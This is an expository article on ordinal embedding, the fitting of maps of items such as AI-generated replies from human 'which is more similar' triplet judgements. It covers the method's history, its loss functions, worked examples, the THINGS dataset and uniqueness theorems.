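# Ordinal embedding from triplet comparisons: what human judgements of AI outputs can reveal about a concept space

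## Triplet judgements, embeddings and the three spaces involved

Ordinal embedding is a statistical method for mapping a set of items from comparisons of how alike they are. The items may be colours, faces, sounds, or texts and pictures produced by an AI model. People answer many questions of the form "Is A more like B or C?", and an algorithm then assigns each item a point so that items people treat as similar lie close together. Psychologists wrote the first programs of this kind in the early 1960s, and machine-learning researchers returned to the problem in the 2000s. The method appeals to people who study AI outputs because nobody has to decide in advance which qualities matter.

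### A map of four replies

Suppose a tenant asks an AI model to help tell a landlord that the boiler is broken, and the model writes four replies. Reply A is a blunt two-line message, B is a polite two-line message, C is a polite full-page letter, and D is a limerick about the boiler. A rater reads all four and then answers questions such as "Is reply B more like A or more like C?" There are twelve such questions, because each reply can take B's place and the other three make three pairs to choose between.

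Points on a sheet of paper can represent the answers. A is near the lower left corner, B is two centimetres to its right, and C is five centimetres to the right of A and one centimetre higher. D is six centimetres directly above B. The table compares the rater's answers with the distances between the points.

| Reply in question | The rater's order, most similar first | Distances on the page (cm) |
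| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B, C, D | 2.0, 5.1, 6.3 |
| B | A, C, D | 2.0, 3.2, 6.0 |
| C | B, A, D | 3.2, 5.1, 5.8 |
| D | C, B, A | 5.8, 6.0, 6.3 |

In every row the distances increase from left to right, so the drawing agrees with all twelve answers. Nobody could find such a drawing by eye with thousands of replies, so an algorithm has to adjust the points step by step.

### Comparisons, distances and embeddings

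Each reply in the example is an *item*. A *triplet* is an answer to the question "Is item i, the *anchor*, more like item j or item k?" Psychologists have long called this way of asking "the method of triads" (Haghiri, Wichmann and von Luxburg, 2019, *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding*). A *quadruplet* is a judgement of which of two pairs is more similar. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, collected 2,875 quadruplets by showing 25 screens to each of 115 people. Each screen had two pairs of words or pictures, and people picked the pair that seemed closer in meaning. A triplet is a quadruplet whose two pairs share an item. The four replies in the example form six pairs, which allow fifteen comparisons. Twelve of these are triplets, and the other three compare pairs with no reply in common, such as A and B against C and D.

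Many large studies use a third format, the *odd-one-out judgement*, in which the rater sees three items and picks the least similar. If the rater sees A, B and C and picks C, the long letter, then A and B are the most similar pair. This choice gives two triplets, one with A as the anchor (A is closer to B than to C) and one with B as the anchor (B is closer to A than to C). It doesn't give the triplet with C as the anchor, because the rater didn't have to decide whether the letter is more like A or B.

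This gap can matter when one item is always the odd one out, as the limerick, D, is here. Four replies make four sets of three, and the four odd-one-out judgements yield eight of the twelve possible triplets. Three of the missing four have D as their anchor, so the judgements don't show which of the other replies D resembles most. In a larger collection, D would appear alongside other poems and jokes, and would sometimes belong to the similar pair.

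All of these formats assume that the rater feels some degree of difference between each pair of items, which the *dissimilarity* δᵢⱼ represents as a number. A rater who makes no mistakes answers "j" whenever δᵢⱼ is smaller than δᵢₖ. Researchers often assume that dissimilarity is symmetric (δᵢⱼ = δⱼᵢ), but they need not assume that it is a *metric*. A metric must be symmetric, never negative, and zero only between an item and itself, and no detour can be shorter than the direct route (δᵢₖ ≤ δᵢⱼ + δⱼₖ). *Euclidean distance*, the kind a ruler measures, is one of many metrics. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. On the sheet of paper, A lies at (0, 0) and C at (5, 1), so the distance between them is √(25 + 1), or about 5.1 centimetres.

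An *embedding* assigns to each item i a point yᵢ with d coordinates, where d is the embedding dimension; on paper d is 2. *Ordinal embedding* is the search for an embedding whose distances agree with as many of the comparisons as possible. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, write this as a counting problem. Each triplet states that i is closer to j than to k, and the algorithm should choose the points so that as few triplets as possible end up with

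‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² > ‖yᵢ − yₖ‖²,

where the bars stand for Euclidean distance. The drawing of the four replies brings the count to zero. Real raters contradict themselves and one another, and then zero is usually out of reach.

If you slide the drawing across the desk, turn it, flip it over or photocopy it at double size, the larger of any two distances is still the larger, so all twelve answers still hold. A shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling is a *similarity transformation*, and distance comparisons cannot distinguish between versions of a map that differ only in this way. The centimetres in the table therefore mean nothing by themselves, and neither do "right" and "up". The map's shape could carry meaning, such as whether B lies between A and C, or how many times farther D is from B than A is. With only four items, though, the answers don't fully determine the shape either. D could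 move from six to nine centimetres above B without reversing any answer, and this would change the shape because the other three points stay put. More items and answers would narrow the range of positions D could take relative to the other points, but no number of answers can fix the map's size or orientation.

### Why ask for order and not for a number

A researcher could instead ask, "How similar are A and B, from 1 to 7?", but people use rating scales differently. One rater might give the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C the scores 7, 6 and 4, and a more reserved rater might give them 4, 3 and 2. Both put the pairs in the same order, but averaging their scores mixes the similarity they saw with how readily they give high scores. Haghiri and colleagues trace this concern to the psychologist Roger Shepard, who pointed out that people may apply an unknown "response transformation" to a magnitude before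 reporting it. Suppose a rater reports f(δ) in place of δ, where f is any strictly increasing function. Then f(δᵢⱼ) is smaller than f(δᵢₖ) exactly when δᵢⱼ is smaller than δᵢₖ, so f does not affect the answer to a triplet comparison. This also makes it easier to combine several people's answers.

Ratings also depend on the other items being rated. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes an experiment by de Ridder in which people judged the quality of the same images within larger sets skewed towards high or low quality. The surrounding images affected judgements when people scored images one at a time, but had a negligible effect when people compared them. The experiment concerned quality, not similarity, but similarity ratings seem just as susceptible. After ten nearly identical replies, for example, a slightly different one may look very different.

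More direct evidence comes from Demiralp, Bernstein and Heer (2014), who compared three ways of measuring perceived difference for chart design. People rated pairs, answered triplet questions, or arranged the items in space by hand. The triplets gave the most consistent results but took more time and money than either alternative. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) reports a similar result for a related task, scoring how positive or negative words are. With the same total number of annotations, comparisons within groups of four words were more reliable than scores. It is less clear whether comparisons are also easier. Li and colleagues cite research in which a forced choice between pairs lowers mental effort, but the 2017 study describes that effort as particularly hard to quantify, since someone who scores a single word still has to place it relative to the others.

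A triplet answer gives only an order and carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among seven points can carry up to 2.8 bits. *Extracting Human Face Similarity Judgments* notes that a rating is more precise, but that a triplet question may be easier for the rater and so produce less noise. With 1,854 items, there are 1.7 million pairs to rate but about 3.2 billion possible triplet questions. The method is practical only because a small share of these questions can be enough.

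Two things can be alike in several ways, and asking for order does not remove this ambiguity. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) show a picture of a cow statue next to four candidates. The closest candidate depends on whether one compares the cow's colour, its pose or the background. Two raters who attend to different things will give different triplets, and correcting for how they use a scale will not reconcile them.

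### Shepard and Kruskal

The idea of recovering positions from order alone goes back to Bell Telephone Laboratories. Until then, the standard procedure was the metric one Warren Torgerson had published in 1952, which needed numerical estimates of the distances. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, recounts how Shepard began work in 1960 on a program that moved points until the rank order of their distances was as close as possible to the reverse of the rank order of the similarities, in as few dimensions as possible. It first reached a stable arrangement on 17 March 1961. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, presented the program as a way to find coordinates when the data are some unknown, fixed monotonic function of the distances, that is, a function that preserves order or reverses it throughout. In the second part of that work, Shepard tested the program on artificial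 data made by distorting the distances in a known arrangement with such a function. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, then made the idea exact by defining a measure of misfit, still called "stress", and looking for the arrangement that minimizes it. According to Davison, in *Introduction to Multidimensional Scaling and Its Applications*, psychologists began to use scaling frequently only after these papers. Ordinal embedding is still also called non-metric multidimensional scaling, but the older programs need a ranking of all the pairs, while the newer algorithms can use whatever triplets have been collected.

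### Model space, rater space and fitted embedding

When the items are AI outputs, three arrangements of the same items are involved, and they are easy to confuse.

The *model space* is the set of points given by an AI model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads or writes. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point. Anyone with access to the model's internals can calculate the distance between replies A and B in this space without using human judgements.

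The *rater space* is the arrangement of outputs that a rater is assumed to use when judging similarity. Nobody can observe it, so it is a hypothesis about why a rater's answers are consistent with one another. The hypothesis can be false, because the rater might judge by length in one question and by tone in the next, in which case no single arrangement underlies the answers.

The *fitted embedding* is the algorithm's output. It is an estimate of the rater space, but some of its features come from the fitting, not the rater. For example, the researcher chose the number of dimensions, and the algorithm had to give the limerick a position even though six centimetres and nine would have fit the rater's answers equally well.

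The word "embedding" adds to the confusion, because engineers also use it for the list of numbers that a model assigns to a text or an image. Those lists belong to the model space. Li and colleagues, for example, had twelve such "embedding models" choose between the same two pairs that a person had seen. Each model's choice was the pair with the higher cosine similarity, a score based on the angle between two lists of numbers. The models' choices only partly agreed with people's. The study compared model spaces with human answers without fitting an embedding, and its result is a reason not to assume that a model and its readers arrange things alike.

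In the boiler example, the AI model writes four replies. The rater reads them, weighs whatever seems to matter, and answers. Because the rater produces the answer, ordinal embedding directly addresses the rater space. The model influences the answer only through the words on the screen, so any conclusion about the model's internals needs a further argument.

### The THINGS odd-one-out dataset

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) collected triplet judgements on a very large scale for *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. THINGS is a database of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, from animals and tools to grass and sand, chosen to represent the nameable things in American English. The similarity task used one photograph of each kind. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw three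 photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. The researchers told them to focus on the objects but gave no criterion for choosing the odd one.

Workers earned ten cents for each batch of twenty choices and could stop after any batch. The median choice took under three seconds. 14,025 workers made 5,517,400 choices. The researchers then removed workers who had repeatedly clicked too fast, whose choices were overly repetitive, or who had reported more than three different ages. That left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 workers.

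The 1,854 objects form 1.06 billion possible sets of three, and the judgements cover less than half of one per cent of them. At the going rate, the workers' pay for the whole collection comes to about $28,000, whereas judging every possible set once would have cost over $5 million. The researchers drew the sets at random but balanced the draw so that each pair of objects appeared about equally often. On average a pair came up eight times, each time with a third object that changed the context. For example, a dog and a cat look more alike next to a lorry than next to another dog. The researchers also showed some sets to many different people, or twice to the same person, to measure how consistent the answers are.

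The average worker contributed about 380 judgements, far too few to fit a map of 1,854 objects. Any map from these data is therefore a *pooled embedding*, fitted to many raters' answers as if one person had given them all, and how much the raters agree is a separate question.

Researchers still use the data to test new methods. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) reconstructs the similarity of each pair from a fitted embedding and predicts that people will pick the object outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

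The photographs in THINGS are not AI outputs, so the dataset bears on the rater space and the fitted embedding but involves no producing model. Wang and colleagues asked people the same kind of question about AI-generated images and collected 1,044,495 votes on 24,342 sets of three. Their design is nearly the opposite of that of THINGS. They asked about overall similarity and about named aspects such as lighting or pose, and sought five votes on each combination of set and aspect. They generated the three images in each set from variations on one prompt. These sets suit their purpose of training a model to score the similarity of two images, but not fitting a map, which requires each item to appear in many different comparisons, as every photograph in THINGS does.

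## How an embedding is fitted to triplet answers

A fitting program starts from a map that fits the answers poorly, often a random one, and improves it by moving the points a little at a time. The methods differ mainly in how they score a map. The score determines which answers most affect how the points move, and so how much a wrong answer can distort the map.

### Kruskal's procedure

The four boiler replies can illustrate one round of Kruskal's method. The rater's twelve answers happen to put all six pairs in a single order, from most to least similar: A–B, B–C, A–C, C–D, B–D, A–D. Suppose an early draft of the map has A, B and C in their old places but puts the limerick, D, four centimetres above B instead of six. The program measures the six distances and lists them in the rater's order.

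| Pair, most similar first | Distance in the draft (cm) | Target after monotone regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A–B | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| B–C | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| A–C | 5.10 | 4.45 |
| C–D | 4.24 | 4.45 |
| B–D | 4.00 | 4.45 |
| A–D | 4.47 | 4.47 |

The distances should increase down the column, but A–C is longer than all three pairs below it. *Monotone regression* finds the never-decreasing list of numbers closest to the measured distances, by the sum of squared differences. One way to compute it is to go down the list, replace any values that are out of order with their average, and keep merging until the order is right. Here A–C, C–D and B–D all get the value 4.45.

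The new numbers serve as targets, and *stress* measures how far the map is from meeting them. With dᵢⱼ for the distance between points i and j on the map and tᵢⱼ for the target, Haghiri and colleagues write it as

stress = Σ (dᵢⱼ − tᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

For the draft, this is 0.67 / 94, or about 0.007. (Kruskal took the square root, which gives 0.08.) Without the denominator, a program could lower the score just by shrinking the whole map towards a single point.

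The program then holds the targets fixed and moves the points to reduce the stress. A and C move slightly towards each other, and D moves mostly upwards, because it is too close to both B and C. The program computes new targets from the new distances and moves the points again, repeating both steps until the stress stops falling. Meulman describes this as a minimization over the targets nested inside a minimization over the positions. Once D is six centimetres above B, every distance equals its target and the stress is zero.

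Stress does not model how raters make mistakes, and ranking every pair requires many comparisons. Haghiri and colleagues estimate that sorting the 105 pairs among 15 items takes about 700 comparisons. With 50 items, sorting takes about 12,570, while the newer methods need about 570 in two dimensions. By the same formula, sorting the pairs among the 1,854 THINGS photographs would take about 36 million. Haghiri and colleagues also warn that the fitting procedure typically gets stuck in a *local minimum*, an arrangement that no small movement improves even though a better one exists elsewhere.

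### Loss functions for triplets

The newer methods score the map one answer at a time, using a *loss function* that gives each answer a penalty based on where the points are. The program searches for positions that make the total penalty small. Each answer below has the form "i is closer to j than to k".

*Generalized non-metric scaling* (GNMDS), from 2007, charges

max(0, 1 + dᵢⱼ² − dᵢₖ²).

This is a *hinge loss*. It is zero when the squared distance from i to k exceeds the squared distance from i to j by at least 1, and it increases linearly as the difference falls below 1. This margin keeps the program from putting all the points in the same place, because every answer would then have a loss of 1. The margin doesn't exclude any correct map, because a map that orders the distances correctly can be enlarged until it satisfies any margin.

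GNMDS adjusts the *Gram matrix* K rather than the points themselves. Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of points i and j (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results). The squared distance between two points is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, so the loss is a convex function of K and has no local minima worse than the global minimum. However, K can be much larger than a list of coordinates. For the THINGS photographs, it has 3.4 million entries, whereas a two-dimensional map has 3,708 coordinates. Requiring exactly d dimensions would make the problem non-convex, so GNMDS instead adds a penalty that favours few dimensions.

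The hinge loss treats a wrong answer as a constraint that the map has failed to meet. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, instead treated answers as partly random, since the same question can draw different answers from different people, or from one person on different days. They measured how often two workers agreed on a random triplet: 58 per cent of the time for letters of the alphabet, 65 per cent for floor tiles and 68 per cent for neckties. If every question split the crowd in the same proportion, these figures would mean that about 30, 23 and 20 per cent of people give the minority answer. (The paper puts the figure for letters at about 25 per cent, but its calculation leaves out the times when two people agree on the minority answer.)

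A probabilistic method needs a *link function*, a rule that turns the two distances into the probability of each answer. The rule for the *crowd kernel* (CKL) is

P(i is closer to j) = (μ + dᵢₖ²) / (2μ + dᵢⱼ² + dᵢₖ²).

When μ is close to zero, only the ratio of the distances matters. A rater picks the nearer candidate 80 per cent of the time whether the two candidates are at distances 1 and 2 or 10 and 20. Tamuz and colleagues chose this rule because many perceptual systems are similarly insensitive to scale. The small constant μ, together with a requirement that every point lie at distance 1 from the origin, keeps the map from becoming extremely large or small during fitting. The loss for each answer is minus the logarithm of its probability. Adding these losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which is correct only if the answers are independent.

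van der Maaten and Weinberger (2012), in *Stochastic Triplet Embedding*, proposed a different link function. *Stochastic triplet embedding* (STE) uses

P(i is closer to j) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²) / (exp(−dᵢⱼ²) + exp(−dᵢₖ²)).

This equals 1 / (1 + exp(dᵢⱼ² − dᵢₖ²)), so it depends only on the difference between the squared distances. Mistakes are common when the candidates are almost equally far away and very rare otherwise. At distances 1 and 2 the rater picks the nearer candidate 95 per cent of the time, and when both distances double to 2 and 4, practically always. The comparisons alone don't determine the size of the map, but under STE more consistent answers produce a larger fitted map.

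The heavy-tailed variant, *t-STE*, replaces exp(−dᵢⱼ²) with (1 + dᵢⱼ²/α)^(−(α+1)/2), which falls off much more slowly with distance. Users usually set α to d − 1, where d is the number of dimensions, so α = 1 in two dimensions. With α = 1, t-STE has the same link function as the crowd kernel with μ = 1. Wilber (2015) proved in *Learning Concept Embeddings* that the two methods are equivalent in two dimensions for certain settings.

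*Soft ordinal embedding* (SOE), which Terada and von Luxburg introduced in 2014, again uses the hinge, but with plain distances instead of squared ones: max(0, 1 + dᵢⱼ − dᵢₖ).

The table applies all five rules to an answer that contradicts the map. On a line, point i is at 0 and k is at 1, and the rater has said that i is closer to j than to k. In the first case j is at 2, so the map is moderately wrong about this answer. In the second j is at 20, so the map is much further off.

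| Method | Cost of the answer | j at 2 | j at 20 | Assumption about errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNMDS | max(0, 1 + dᵢⱼ² − dᵢₖ²) | 4 | 400 | No error model |
| Crowd kernel, μ = 0.1 | log(1 + (μ + dᵢⱼ²)/(μ + dᵢₖ²)) | 1.6 | 5.9 | Chance of error depends on the ratio of distances |
| STE | log(1 + exp(dᵢⱼ² − dᵢₖ²)) | 3.0 | 399 | Chance of error depends on the difference of squared distances; gross errors almost never happen |
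| t-STE, α = 1 | log(1 + (1 + dᵢⱼ²)/(1 + dᵢₖ²)) | 1.3 | 5.3 | Gross errors happen now and then |
| SOE | max(0, 1 + dᵢⱼ − dᵢₖ) | 2 | 20 | No error model |

If the rater clicked the wrong button, the relevant penalties are those with j at 20. GNMDS and STE penalize this one slip as much as a hundred or more moderate violations, while t-STE penalizes it about as much as four because of its heavy tail. STE adds up the logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm keeps falling as the violation grows. Van der Maaten and Weinberger present STE, too, as penalizing a severe violation nearly the same as a slight one, and Haghiri and colleagues repeat this, but it is true only of the probability itself, which is close to zero in both cases.

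Because of its heavy tail, t-STE keeps pulling j towards i and pushing k away even after the map satisfies an answer. Points that no triplet keeps apart collapse into clumps with gaps between them. Van der Maaten and Weinberger count this as an advantage because it makes groups easier to see. But the method may produce some of a cluster's sharpness, so it seems wise to check whether the cluster also appears with another loss function.

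### One update by hand

Take the same three points under STE, with i at 0, j at 2 and k at 1, and the answer "i is closer to j". The squared distances are 4 and 1, so the model gives this answer a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e³) ≈ 0.05.

The *gradient* shows how fast the logarithm of p would rise as each point moves to the right. With yᵢ, yⱼ and yₖ for the positions, it is

- −2(1 − p)(yⱼ − yᵢ) for j,
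- 2(1 − p)(yₖ − yᵢ) for k,
- 2(1 − p)(yⱼ − yₖ) for i.

A step of size 0.1 moves each point by a tenth of its gradient.

| Point | Start | Gradient | After one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| i | 0 | +1.91 | 0.19 |
| j | 2 | −3.81 | 1.62 |
| k | 1 | +1.91 | 1.19 |

Points i and k move to the right by the same amount, so the distance between them is still 1. All of the improvement comes from the distance between i and j, which falls from 2 to 1.43. The probability is now 1 / (1 + exp(1.43² − 1²)), or about 0.26. The order is still wrong, because j is farther from i than k is. A second step of the same size raises the probability to 0.46, and a third raises it to 0.59 and brings j closer to i than k is.

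The factor 1 − p sets the strength of the push. It is close to 1 while the map contradicts the answer and falls towards zero once the map clearly agrees. In real data each point takes part in many triplets, and the program adds up all their gradients before moving any points. The points settle where the pushes balance, and some answers stay violated because the others outweigh them. Standard optimizers adjust the step size automatically. The Python library cblearn, for example, can fit STE with either L-BFGS-B or Adam. To guard against local minima, Haghiri and colleagues ran every method from ten random starting maps and kept the result that violated the fewest triplets.

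### A systematic comparison

Vankadara and colleagues ran about 500 experiments with ten algorithms on 15 datasets, the largest with 581,012 items. They took items with known coordinates, such as the pixel values of handwritten digits, drew triplets at random and computed each answer from the true distances instead of asking human raters. They could then compare the fitted map with the original, which is impossible when the original is a rater's own concept space.

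Apart from looking at the maps, they used four measures:

- *Triplet error* is the share of triplets that the map gets wrong. They calculated it for the triplets used in fitting (training error) and for 10,000 fresh ones (test error).
- *Procrustes disparity* is the mismatch that remains after rotating and flipping the fitted map to lie as closely as possible over the original. A random map scores about 1.
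- *Nearest-neighbour error* is the share of items whose label, such as which digit an image shows, a program guesses wrongly from the labels of nearby items on the map.
- *Running time* is how long the fitting takes.

The number of triplets mattered more than the choice of algorithm. As the number of triplets increased, the disparity dropped quite suddenly between 0.5 and 1 times n d log n, where n is the number of items and d the embedding dimension. The same expression appears in theoretical guarantees of recovery. For 1,854 items in two dimensions, with logarithms to base 2, n d log n is about 40,000 triplets. On most datasets, with fewer than half that many triplets for the dataset's own n and d, no algorithm reconstructed the original better than a random map.

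SOE recovered the original points best when triplets were plentiful and contained few errors. Only SOE's training error came close to zero on every dataset, which is surprising because ordinal embedding is computationally hard in the worst case. Its test error also stayed nearly constant as the number of items grew, while the other methods' test error rose. A neural network with almost the same loss function seems to have got stuck on one set of digits, so the loss function alone can't explain SOE's success. In the experiment that varied the number of triplets, STE beat t-STE on seven of the ten datasets, both at reconstructing the original points and at preserving nearest neighbours. This is evidence against the common belief that t-STE preserves neighbourhoods better.

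The experiments with noise are probably the most relevant to human answers. Vankadara and colleagues either flipped answers at random or added random errors to the distances before comparing them. At low noise, SOE matched or beat every other method. At moderate to high noise, SOE, STE, t-STE and a version of the crowd kernel that moves the points directly performed about equally well. The workers who compared letters and neckties disagreed often enough that the result at moderate to high noise may be the better guide to crowdsourced data. If so, the choice among these four methods matters less than collecting enough answers.

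GNMDS and the original crowd kernel performed worst, though they ran fastest. An earlier paper, *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (Kleindessner and von Luxburg, 2016), gives some reason for caution about this ranking. It used GNMDS, the crowd kernel and t-STE to sort handwritten digits into groups. When the triplets were random and 15 per cent of the answers were wrong, GNMDS seemed to do best. But in another experiment, where every question compared an item's distances to two members of a small fixed set of "landmark" items, GNMDS did no better than random grouping. The two studies used different software and settings, and grouping digits correctly is easier than recovering a whole map. Even so, a method's rank evidently depends on which questions people answer and what the map is for.

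Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou (2026), in *Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis using LLMs and triplet loss*, cite the 2019 comparison as their reason for using SOE. They wanted to group 58 medical studies of children born very early, and had a language model from the GPT-5.4 family answer the triplet questions in place of people. They fitted a two-dimensional map to 1,160 answers, passing through the data 300 times. The share of violated triplets reached its minimum, just under 10 per cent, after about 150 passes and then rose slightly, while the loss kept falling. This can happen because the loss also depends on how badly the map violates each answer and on whether a satisfied answer has the full margin. They kept the map with the fewest violations. Other samples of 1,160 answers gave maps that differed moderately in layout but had the same overall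 structure.

### What a low training error leaves open

A map can satisfy nearly all the answers and still be wrong. The simplest reason is that there are too few answers, as with the limerick, so more than one map fits and the program returns whichever it reaches first. In experiments by Vankadara and colleagues, most algorithms had low training errors in the same range where their maps reconstructed the original poorly.

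When answers are noisy, a low training error can be a bad sign. If the true arrangement contradicts about 20 per cent of the answers, a map with a training error of 10 per cent must have fitted some of the mistakes. Contradictory answers can also make zero error impossible. Kleindessner and von Luxburg counted 9,349 pairs of directly contradictory answers in a collection of 190,376 triplets about 100 pictures of food. Any map violates one answer in each pair, so its error on this collection is at least 4.9 per cent. Researchers sometimes delete inconsistent answers before fitting. Van der Maaten and Weinberger did so with a survey about musicians, which cut 22,310 triplets to 9,107. A low error on the remaining triplets is weak evidence that the map would fit the full survey well.

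The usual remedy is *cross-validation*. Haghiri and colleagues divide the answers into several parts, fit the map without one part, test it on that part, and repeat until each part has been used once as the test. This exposes a map that has merely fitted mistakes, but it can miss errors in fine detail. In a collection of 1,000 items, each item is the anchor of about 500,000 possible triplets, and only 45 of these compare two of its ten nearest neighbours. A map could scramble the order within every such neighbourhood, and this would make it wrong on fewer than one in 10,000 random triplets.

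van der Maaten and Weinberger found a gap of this kind in practice. They fitted two-dimensional maps of 1,000 handwritten digits with GNMDS, the crowd kernel, STE and t-STE, and every map predicted between 63 and 66 per cent of the held-out triplets. Yet the nearest item on the map showed a different digit 66 per cent of the time with t-STE and more than 80 per cent of the time with the others. They then made larger maps, of 5,000 digits from a million triplets. The four methods violated about the same share of triplets, roughly 20 per cent, but produced maps that looked dramatically different. Someone with only the triplets, and no labels to check against, would have had little basis for choosing among the four.

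## What complete and error-free comparisons determine

Suppose a rater judges similarity by the distances in one fixed arrangement of items and answers every possible triplet question correctly. If a map agrees with all of these answers but is still wrong, the cause must be the limits of triplet questions, not noise or missing data.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the items' true positions in d dimensions and y₁, …, yₙ their positions on a map. The map agrees with every answer if, for all i, j and k,

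‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ < ‖yᵢ − yₖ‖ exactly when ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ < ‖xᵢ − xₖ‖.

Any similarity transformation of the true arrangement produces the same answers. If no other arrangement did, the shape of the true arrangement would be *identifiable* from the answers.

With a finite number of items and no ties, other shapes always meet the condition too. On the map of the four boiler replies, the smallest difference between two compared distances is in D's row, where C is 5.83 centimetres away and B is 6.00. All four replies could move 0.4 millimetres in any direction without changing any answer. D alone can move much farther, as the first section showed. Each additional item adds answers and leaves the points less room to move. Mathematicians took several decades to prove that this room shrinks to zero as the number of items grows.

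### From one dimension to many

The earliest result comes from economics, in Suppes and Winet's *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), which aimed to measure how much a person values things. In its example, a housewife receives a toaster and a waxer, and may trade either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which trade she gains more from. Each trade involves a pair of items, so her choice is a quadruplet comparison on a one-dimensional scale of value. The paper proves that if her choices satisfy eleven axioms, one can give every item a number so that the differences between the numbers reproduce all her comparisons. Any two such sets of numbers differ only in their zero point and unit, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

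One axiom requires an item exactly halfway between any two others. Repeated halving then divides the distance between two items into quarters, eighths and so on. Suppes and Winet admit in a footnote that six appliances cannot satisfy the axioms, but they expected larger collections to come progressively closer.

Shepard took up the problem in several dimensions in 1966 and assumed that the items fill the whole space. A map that preserves the order of distances also keeps equal distances equal, so it turns every sphere into another sphere. By a known theorem, such a map must be either a similarity transformation or a transformation that includes an inversion, which swaps points near some centre with points far from it. An inversion would reverse some comparisons, so only similarity transformations remain. Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional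 Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding*, point out that Shepard also assumed, without saying so, that the map reaches every point of the space. This does not immediately follow from the fact that the map preserves order.

Neither result covers finite collections, and real collections are finite. Kleindessner and von Luxburg (2014) proved in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding* that all the quadruplet comparisons among a large but finite set of points determine the arrangement approximately, up to a similarity transformation. Researchers had conjectured this since the 1960s.

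### The theorem for triplets

Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to triplets. This was not a foregone conclusion, because triplets never compare two pairs that have no item in common. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The items lie in a region of d-dimensional Euclidean space, and the researcher knows d.
- The region is bounded, connected (all in one piece) and open (every point in it has some room on all sides, in all d dimensions).
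- As the number of items grows, they become *dense* in the region, so that every spot, however small, eventually contains an item.
- The rater answers every triplet question exactly.

For each n, take any map of the first n items that reverses none of the answers. The maps must all fit within some fixed bounded area, since otherwise one could enlarge a map and its errors without limit. Then there are similarity transformations S₁, S₂, … such that

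the largest of the distances ‖yᵢ − Sₙ(xᵢ)‖ for i = 1, …, n tends to 0 as n grows.

The guarantee covers the worst-placed item as well as the average one, although for triplets it may leave out items in any sharp corners of the region. A map of finitely many items need not be exactly right, but all the maps that agree with the answers approach the same shape.

### Why order is enough

Suppose infinitely many items are dense in the region, and let f take each item's true position to its position on the map. The proof assumes only that f preserves order, meaning that if x is closer to y than to z, then f(x) is no farther from f(y) than from f(z).

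The proof first shows that f has no jumps. Suppose x and x′ are very close together, but f puts them a centimetre apart on the map. We can pick a sequence of items along a straight line from x, with the first step slightly longer than the distance from x to x′ and each later step slightly longer than the last. Consecutive steps share an item, so a triplet compares them, and each step on the map must be at least as long as the one before. Every step on the map is therefore at least a centimetre long, and further triplets keep all the items in the sequence at least a centimetre apart there. The closer x and x′ are in the original space, the more items fit along the line. But a bounded map can hold only a limited number of points a centimetre apart, so f must keep close items close.

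If y and z are equally far from x, moving z slightly outwards makes y closer to x than z is, so f(y) is no farther from f(x) than f(z) is. Because f is continuous, this still holds when z returns to its original position. The same argument with y and z swapped shows that f(z) is no farther from f(x) than f(y) is, so the two are equally far from f(x). Therefore f maps isosceles triangles to isosceles triangles and equilateral triangles to equilateral ones.

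In two dimensions, two equilateral triangles that share an edge can locate the midpoint m of x and y, where x is the tip of one triangle and y is the tip of the other. The point m is also the midpoint of the shared edge. On the map, both triangles are still equilateral and still share an edge, so f(x) and f(y) are mirror images across that edge. (They could coincide only if f mapped all of these points to one.) Since m is equally far from both ends of the shared edge, f(m) lies on the line through f(x) and f(y). It is also equally far from f(x) and f(y), so it is their midpoint. In three dimensions, two regular tetrahedra that share a face can locate the midpoint in the same way. Suppes and Winet needed an axiom to guarantee midpoints, but here the density of the items guarantees them.

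If f preserves midpoints, it also preserves quarters, eighths and so on, and because it has no jumps, it preserves every proportion along a line. This makes f *affine*, which means it keeps straight lines straight and evenly spaced points evenly spaced, although it might still turn a square into a parallelogram. So far the argument works only within small neighbourhoods. Because the region is connected, a chain of overlapping neighbourhoods links any two points. Two affine maps that agree on an overlap agree everywhere, so a single affine map applies throughout the region.

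Finally, all points on a circle are equally far from its centre, and f keeps them equally far from the image of the centre. An affine map that stretched one direction more than another would turn the circle into an ellipse, so f must stretch every direction equally. It is therefore a similarity transformation.

The result for finite collections follows by contradiction. Suppose that, however large n became, some maps stayed a fixed distance away from every similarity transformation. Some sequence of these maps would then converge to a limit. That limit would preserve order on the whole dense set, so it would have to be a similarity transformation, which contradicts the assumption. This proves that the error goes to zero as n grows, but it doesn't give the rate.

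### How fast the error shrinks

Arias-Castro measures how well the items fill the region by ε, the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest item. With all quadruplets, no item's error exceeds a constant times ε, where the constant depends on the number of dimensions and the shape of the region. With triplets, the bound is a constant times √ε, which is much weaker when ε is small. For example, √ε is 0.1 when ε is 0.01. Arias-Castro gives the triplet rate only in a remark, without a full proof, and requires a region without sharp corners.

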